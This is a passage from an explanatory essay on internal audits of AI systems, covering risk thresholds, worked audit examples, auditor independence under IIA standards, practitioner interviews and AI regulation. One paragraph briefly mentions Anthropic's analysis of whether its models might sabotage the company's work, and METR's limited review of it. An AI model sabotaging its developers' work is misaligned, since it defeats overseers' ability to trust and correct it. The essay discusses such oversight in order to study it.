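Raji and colleagues similarly write that a mitigation plan should reduce risks "to the extent reasonably practicable". For the booth, suppose the company has a million customers a year, 100,000 of them in group B. Retraining costs £40,000 and prevents 10,000 missed smiles in the first year, or £4 for each one. That seems reasonable for a guest who would otherwise go home without a picture. Another round of retraining might cost £200,000 and prevent only 1,000 misses, or £200 for each one. The company could fairly refuse to pay that when a guest could press the button instead.

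But the calculation disadvantages small groups. If group B made up 1 percent of customers instead of 10 percent, the first round of retraining would cost £40 for each missed smile it prevented. The failure would be just as bad for each guest, yet the company could more easily justify not fixing it. ALARP therefore cannot determine how equally a system must treat different groups.

A company can address this by combining the two approaches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes industries that treat risks above a set limit as unacceptable and require risks below it to be ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, adds a lower region where risks are broadly acceptable. The booth's auditors could refuse any failure rate above 10 percent in any group, accept any rate below 2 percent, and apply ALARP in between. The original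 booth would fail however small group B was. The repaired one would be in the middle region, and the company would have to show why further repairs were not worth their cost.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP as a compromise between the European Commission's proposal to reduce risks "as far as possible" and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". The Act instead requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. A literal reading could require the £200,000 retraining, although the same article of the Act also calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures.

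### Refusing a use whatever the score

Some uses are unacceptable even if the system works perfectly. EU law generally bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, so a shop could not use even an accurate smile detector to judge its staff's mood. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, reports that they increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten and that the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

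A regulator or company can also prohibit a use of AI because its risk can't be estimated well enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that regulators could disallow uses in areas such as health care and lending when risk estimates are highly uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level. This rule would block some systems that would have turned out to be safe, but it would also keep companies from gaining an advantage by testing too little to find problems.

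Scores are least useful when the possible harm is enormous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a launch had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so a reckless launch would get the same score as a careful one. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But if the harm really were infinite, no precaution would be grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would require the company not to launch.

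### The decisions on the two clients

Raji and colleagues conclude that Company X could be confident in approving the photo booth once it meets certain conditions, including the permission screen, the privacy notice and retraining on more diverse data. They also suggest that the company treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph instead of a sign of happiness.

These conditions list work for the team, but none sets a maximum failure rate for the new version. The team could retrain the detector and add the notices, and the detector could still miss 15 percent of group B's smiles. Company X should test the booth again and approve it only if its failure rate is within a limit the company set before seeing the results.

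For the child abuse screening tool, Raji and colleagues expect that the project may stall or be cancelled. They want further inquiry into the ethics of using the tool and into whether the team can carry out the mitigation plan.

The agency can't base this decision on any score, because the better choice can change with the ratio of harms. In an example with invented numbers, the agency can choose between two versions of the tool.

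| For every 10,000 calls | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger missed | 10 | 5 |
| Safe families investigated | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total harm if a missed child counts as 19 investigations | 1,190 | 1,295 |
| Total harm if a missed child counts as 99 investigations | 1,990 | 1,695 |

Version 1 is better if a missed child counts for less than 40 needless investigations, and Version 2 is better if it counts for more. More testing cannot show which weighting is right. Even agreement on the weighting would not settle who should bear the harm, or whether the agency should use families' health records to score them at all.

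Cancelling the tool has risks too, because hotline workers would still decide which families to investigate, and they also make mistakes. The auditors should compare the tool with that practice and with less dangerous uses of it, such as offering voluntary help to families with high scores. A false positive would then lead to an unwanted offer instead of an investigation, as long as refusing the offer did not count against the family. If the agency could not guarantee this, or could not justify using the records, the auditors should recommend cancellation.

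### The design history file and the audit report

Raji and colleagues want the design history file to let a reader reconstruct the key decisions made during development, so the company has to keep old versions of documents. If the booth's file contained only the final FMEA, with its RPN of 45, nobody could see that the score had fallen from 336 to 144 without a repair.

They also want the file to point to documents showing that the product follows the company's values and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That wording is unfortunate because it could lead a team to collect only favourable evidence. The file should also keep failed tests, rejected designs and objections, including those from cancelled projects, because the next team to propose a similar tool will need them.

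Liu and colleagues' summary report includes the test results, the mitigation plan, the final decisions and any lessons for other systems. They also want developers and hospitals to discuss the findings openly, and users to know about changes to the system and, ideally, the reasons for them.

### When to reopen the audit

An audit applies to one version of a system in one use. Before launch, the company should decide which events will reopen the audit and how much of it the auditors will repeat.

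| Event | Photo booth example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developers retrain the detector | All the tests, including those it passed before |
| Changed setting or control | The company raises the smile threshold or removes the button | The FMEA rows that depend on it, and their tests |
| New location | The booth moves from weddings to discos | Severity scores, and tests under coloured lights |
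| New use | A shop wants to measure its customers' happiness | The whole audit, from scoping |
| Incident or near miss | A technician finds stored face images before anyone copies them | The row for that failure, and checks on other booths |

Near misses belong in the table because, as Liu and colleagues note, another site may lack the safeguard that prevented harm. The company should also set a date for the next audit in case none of these events happens.

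The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture as an example and also covers a change in intended purpose. Changes in a system that keeps learning after launch do not count if the developer planned and assessed them in advance.

Small updates can add up without any of them seeming substantial. If each new version of the detector missed 1 percentage point more of group B's smiles, the miss rate would rise from 5 to 15 percent in ten updates. The company should compare each version with the last one the auditors tested, not just with the previous release.

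### Signs that the decision came first

Raji and colleagues warn that audits can become acts of "reputation management". Suppose the booth company published this summary: "The booth succeeded for 95.8 percent of customers, and we reduced the risk priority number for missed smiles from 336 to 144." Both figures are correct in the invented example, but they describe the booth before anyone repaired it. The average doesn't show the 15 percent failure rate in group B, and the risk priority number fell only because the team changed the detection score.

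A reader should first look for failure rates by group, with the number of people tested, and for the three scores behind each RPN. Dates can be just as important, because the auditors may have had little influence on the launch if the company signed rental contracts before the tests or set its limit after seeing the results. The reader can also check whether the testers tested for the failures ranked highest in the FMEA, and whether the company left difficult repairs until after launch or assigned them to no one.

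None of these signs proves bad faith. A team may have a good reason to change a limit after testing, such as finding that the original limit counted people who had not smiled. In that case, the design history file should contain both limits, the result under each and the reason for the change. It should also contain a note, written before the tests, of what result would lead the auditors to recommend against launch.

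## Who runs the audit and how independent they are

The photo booth's developers know the smile detector better than anyone else, but they also want to launch it. A company therefore has to divide the audit so that people who know the product supply the facts and people less involved with it evaluate those facts.

### The three lines model

Many companies, particularly in finance, already divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association for internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the three lines. The first line provides the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line contributes expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is the internal audit function, a department that evaluates how well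 the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept this structure.

SMACTR does not use the three lines. The table shows one way to apply them to the booth.

| Who | Place in the model | Work in the photo booth audit |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | First line | Writes the product requirements, model card and datasheet; repairs the booth |
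| Responsible AI specialists | Second line | Lead the social impact assessment and the FMEA |
| Testers | Second line | Recruit the test groups and count missed smiles |
| Internal audit function | Third line | Checks whether the specialists and testers did their work properly |
| Executives | In charge of the first and second lines | Decide on launch and answer for the remaining risk |
| Board | Above all three lines | Hears from internal audit and can overrule the executives |

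Schuett points out that "internal audit" has two meanings. In corporate governance, it is the work of the third-line department. Elsewhere, it means any audit that employees carry out, and he places SMACTR in this looser category. Under the division above, most of SMACTR's work belongs to the second line, and the internal audit function would check that work instead of doing it. For the booth, internal auditors would check whether the testers set their limit on missed smiles before they saw the 15 percent failure rate, and whether anyone lowered a detection score when nothing had been repaired.

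The two kinds of work lead to different reports. A chief risk officer might tell the board that the booth fails 4.2 percent of customers, while the head of internal audit (the chief audit executive) would report how reliable that figure is.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps. For example, the testers might examine the detector and the security team might inspect the disk, each assuming the other has checked who can change the smile threshold remotely. The IIA's standards make the chief audit executive responsible for coordinating such reviews. But the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9 percent reported a mature system for coordinating their checks.

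### Schuett's case for frontier developers

Schuett argues that companies building the most capable general-purpose models need a third line, meaning an internal audit function. His first reason is that their risk management may not work as well as they believe. The people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and because they want to release it, they may unknowingly play down a worrying result. They may also leave some capabilities untested, or rely on laboratory results that do not carry over to real use. An internal auditor could ask how the developers chose their tests and challenge their reading of the results.

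The same incentive affects safety policies. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff who assess the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, interview participants and read documents to see whether the company is following its policy or only completing the formalities.

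His second reason is that the board's non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. He soon returned, and several of the directors left. The episode shows how much a board's information can matter, but Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything.

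Third, employees could take concerns to internal audit. An engineer who believed a model was dangerous might not want to tell a manager who planned to release it, or to send confidential information to a journalist. An internal auditor could take the case to the board. Schuett notes that this is not a typical role for internal auditors, so a company would have to assign it to them explicitly.

He also gives three limitations: audits slow a company down, managers can find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. On delay, he argues that a rushed release can cost more than a late one. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The risk of such a loss gives companies more reason to look for errors that investors will notice than for errors unlikely to affect the share price, such as a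 photo booth ignoring some guests.

Schuett cites studies of other industries that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention, stronger internal controls and higher financial performance. These associations may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors. In 2024 he found no sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function, so there was no comparable evidence for those companies.

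### Where SMACTR conflicts with the profession's standards

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) warn of "self-review bias", the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work. Internal auditors must not assess activities they were previously responsible for. The standards presume that auditors cannot objectively assess an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months.

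SMACTR's auditors come close to auditing their own work in several places. Raji and colleagues let them "craft documents themselves" when the product team has not written them. The auditors also help the engineers write the FMEA and the mitigation plan. They may then review the plan for management, which means judging repairs they proposed.

Some kinds of help compromise independence more than others. If the booth's datasheet is missing, the standards allow an auditor to advise the product team on what it should contain. An auditor who writes the datasheet in March has done the product team's work and should leave the checking to a colleague until the following March. Deciding which repairs the company will pay for is more serious still, because under the IIA's 2026 revision of the three lines model, internal auditors must not make management's decisions.

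There is a good reason for the joint work in SMACTR, however. If an auditor only reports that the booth misses closed-mouth smiles, the engineers may not know what to do, whereas an auditor who has seen the design can suggest a manual button. The IIA itself says that independence does not require complete isolation. It cites a survey in which 80 percent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to independence in responsibilities shared by the second and third lines. But many of them were presumably judging arrangements they took part in, so self-review bias could have affected their answers too.

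A company can largely avoid this conflict by assigning the two kinds of work to different people. Responsible AI specialists can run SMACTR as written, including the joint mitigation plan, and internal auditors who took no part can check a sample of the results. When a chief audit executive also manages second-line work, the IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards. Under the IIA's standards, these include having an independent party oversee any audit of that work. A small company may have to hire someone from outside to do this.

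### What practitioners told researchers

A chart of responsibilities does not show whether reviewers can get anything changed. For their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August of that year. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

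Interviewees from four of the six companies said their companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Where these reviews were opt-in, teams adopted them unevenly, and a team building a photo booth, for example, would have little reason to volunteer.

Incentives also worked against the reviewers. Companies rewarded product teams for launching features and research teams for publishing papers, so both could see a risk review as a delay. One ethics analyst said of the job, "it's not revenue generating work." A research scientist said a product team might welcome a proposed fix but still reject it because it would not improve the team's performance measures.

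Some reviewers could find problems but had no power to require fixes, so they had to build partnerships with the teams that controlled the model. Some fixes would have taken months or years, and available resources and the product team's priorities determined which ones went ahead.

Responsibility was unclear even for basic tasks. One product manager asked whether the research team or the product managers should check that a dataset for adversarial testing was representative. A programme manager described teams that had no guidance on what counted as fair enough and worried about their own liability if they got it wrong. The photo booth team would face the same uncertainty over its 3 and 5 percent failure rates. An executive could remove that uncertainty by setting the acceptable failure rate and signing for the decision.

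One research manager also said they had only a month to create a dataset for adversarial testing, including thinking of keywords that might make the model go wrong. Others said their teams lacked people with the right experience, particularly of life outside the United States, and that the company did not reward the time spent finding such people and explaining the project to them.

Sociologists and engineers also disagreed about what to look for; according to one product manager, the sociologists thought in terms of harm and the engineers in terms of failure. A combined audit needs both, and its FMEA form at least has them in the same row.

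The researchers then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it.

| | What interviewees liked | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Ordered steps; similar to exercises some already used | Says little about how people and the system interact; hard to divide a model into functions |
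| STPA | Starts with the people affected and what they could lose; shows how systems connect | Simplifies social relationships; needs more training and more cooperation between teams |

Interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure, and many wanted to use them earlier in development, but they doubted their companies were ready. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new kind of employee. For STPA in particular, interviewees wanted concrete evidence that it worked before investing in it.

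Scoring also troubled them. One research scientist said a concern could be serious without anyone knowing whether it was 10 or 90 percent likely to come true. That range would cover several scores on the booth's occurrence scale, so a team in this position should record the uncertainty instead of picking a number to complete the form.

The study's interviewees were not safety engineers and gave only first impressions of the two methods, without using either on a real system. Two of them discussed only one method because time ran out. Most came from large multinational companies and lived in North America, and confidentiality restricted what some could say. The researchers found them through their own contacts and recommendations from other interviewees, which may have favoured people with similar views. Only two were engineers, so the account of product teams comes mainly from people who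 review or manage their work. The paper also does not give the number of people who reported each problem.

Even so, the complaints are plausible because they fit together. If reviews are optional, reviewers need the product team's goodwill, and they may lose it by recommending a delay. An earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, also found that weak incentives and the pace of development made hazard analysis hard to introduce.

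### What companies disclose

The largest developers separate some of these roles. At Microsoft, product teams complete the impact assessment, the Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses, and a separate AI Red Team attacks the company's systems. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles. Before a release, the company also uses evaluators outside the development team, with test questions that the developers have not seen, so the developers cannot train the model to pass them.

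Anthropic has a team explicitly tasked with showing how the company's own alignment methods could fail. In 2025, the company also wrote an internal analysis of whether its models might sabotage its work, then had METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review it. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. METR was therefore better able to check Anthropic's reasoning than the facts behind it.

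Each of these disclosures covers only part of a combined audit, such as an impact review or a set of adversarial tests, and a reader cannot trace a named harm from the impact assessment through the failure list to a test result and a launch decision. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a framework describes what a company plans to do. The hip fracture audit comes closer to a complete example, although the researchers had trained the model themselves.

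That audit is also evidence that people can find serious faults in their own work. But the auditors were free to publish their results and had no product launch to protect, which is rarely true of a company's employees.

### What the rules require

The main rules on AI ask for internal oversight in different forms. None of them requires a combined audit of a photo booth.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
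|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts the standard | Internal audits at planned intervals by objective and impartial auditors | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Someone responsible for checking that systemic risk management is adequate, with results going to the board or its equivalent | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Risk management and a quality management system that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff | Main duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
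| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | A published safety framework that covers internal governance; an anonymous reporting channel | In force since 1 January 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the four that requires internal audits by name, but those audits cover the company's management system. An auditor could confirm that the photo booth company assesses the impact of its products and follows its own procedures without testing a single booth. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. Customers can see from a certificate that an outside certifier accepted the system, but not what the internal audits found.

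The EU code lets companies choose who does the checking. A developer could give the task to an internal audit function, an outside firm or some other group, as long as the results reach the governing body. Schuett notes that the AI Act itself has no rule on internal audit functions.

SB 53 does more to protect the people who do the work. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who reported that a booth ignored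 autistic guests would have to rely on another law for protection.

### Whether employees can judge their employer

Critics of internal audits object that employees cannot freely judge the company that pays them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and co-wrote the SMACTR paper, have become the best-known examples. Both left Google within about 13 months of the paper's publication.

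In late 2020, Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She said she would agree if Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review and had ignored relevant research, including work on reducing the problems they described.

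Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity at the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of that treatment.

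Google and the two researchers still disagree about why these departures happened, and the dispute with Gebru began over a research paper, not a product audit. The cases therefore do not show that Google suppressed an audit finding, but they do show that managers may control the publications and jobs of employees who criticise their technology. That might discourage cautious colleagues from raising similar criticism. Neither researcher worked in an internal audit function that reported directly to the board, so the cases are weak evidence about whether such a function would have protected them.

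Twitter's ethics team offers evidence that an internal team can judge its employer honestly, but only while the employer is willing to keep it. In 2021, the team published a study showing that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men, a fault much like the photo booth's. The team's work led Twitter to largely stop using the tool. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off almost the entire team in mass redundancies.

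### Reporting to the board

The IIA tries to protect auditors from managers by giving the board control over hiring and firing the chief audit executive. The board also approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the chief audit executive at least once a year without managers present. If the auditors and senior managers disagree about a finding, the board must hear the facts and decide whether to intervene.

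For the booth, this would mean an executive could still launch with a 15 percent failure rate in group B, but could not stop the auditors from telling the board, which might support the launch anyway. The auditors have no veto, and giving them one would make them responsible for a decision they are supposed to check.

This protection depends on a board that is independent of the chief executive. The standards define the board as the highest governing body, but if a company has none, the head of the organisation or its senior managers can count as the board. An auditor in a small company run by its founder might therefore report to the person whose decisions they are reviewing. When Musk bought Twitter, he dissolved its board and became the sole director, so an auditor who reported to the board would have been reporting to him.

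### Access, pay and budgets

Auditors also need access that the product team cannot refuse. Under the IIA's standards, auditors should have unrestricted access, and a late answer to a request for information may count as interference. If the booth were due to launch in two weeks and its developers took three weeks to hand over the diagnostic logs, the delay would block the audit just as a refusal would.

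Pay and budgets can have the same effect. An auditor judged mainly on feedback from the managers being audited has a reason to overlook the missed smiles, and one rewarded for the number of problems found has a reason to report every wasted print as a separate finding. The standards warn against both practices. A company can also cut the audit budget until the auditors cannot do their work, which the standards count as a threat to independence.

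A frontier developer has a legitimate reason to limit access to some material, such as the files that contain a trained model, because a thief could misuse them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests tiered access and secure rooms. The company should at least record each restriction in the audit report, so the board knows which conclusions rest on documents the auditors saw and which rest on what someone told them.

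The same paper reports that frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, while companies usually audit even their high-risk areas once a year. An annual audit would therefore cover only one of roughly three releases. Reviewing every release in depth would be expensive, so the paper recommends annual audits as a baseline and faster, narrower reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected risk appears. Such a review would still take about half the time between releases.

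### Publication and outside review

Publishing an audit lets people outside the company check it. Raji and colleagues published their worked example and named the source of its figures, so readers can discover that the photo booth's datasheet reverses the skin tone percentages. That mistake could have gone unnoticed for years if the datasheet had been confidential.

Auditors who know that the public will read their report may choose softer words, and lawyers may ask them to. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the full file for the board and outside reviewers, and publishing only the failure rates by group, the limits it set and the date it set them. The company would find it hard to make those numbers look better without falsifying them.

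Companies can bring in outsiders at different points. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows the systems and can see sensitive material | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Internal head with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with visible outside experts | Responsibility for findings can become unclear |
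| Outside firm | Quick to set up and more independent in appearance | Knows the systems less well and must receive sensitive data |

The paper favours the mixed arrangement for frontier developers. This seems sensible, although its ratings of the options are based on judgement rather than on measuring which one finds more faults. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo used an outside firm for its internal audits in 2018, moved to a mixed team, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

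An outside firm may still lack independence, because it depends on the company for its next contract and may hope to sell it consultancy or software as well. Having the board choose the firm would help, as would barring the firm from selling anything else to the company.

Governments could act as reviewers that the company does not pay, but the arrangement in the United States is voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework for working with frontier developers before they release a model widely. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it did not plan to publish the framework. Officials may still find faults that a company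 missed, but the public cannot tell what they looked for.

The photo booth company is unlikely to attract a government reviewer, but as the client it can review the work of Company X, the consultancy that builds the detector. It could ask for the test results before paying and send its own staff to pose with their mouths closed. Because the client and the consultancy both want a quick launch, the client should also invite a few people who do not smile for photographs and let them report directly to whoever signs the contract.
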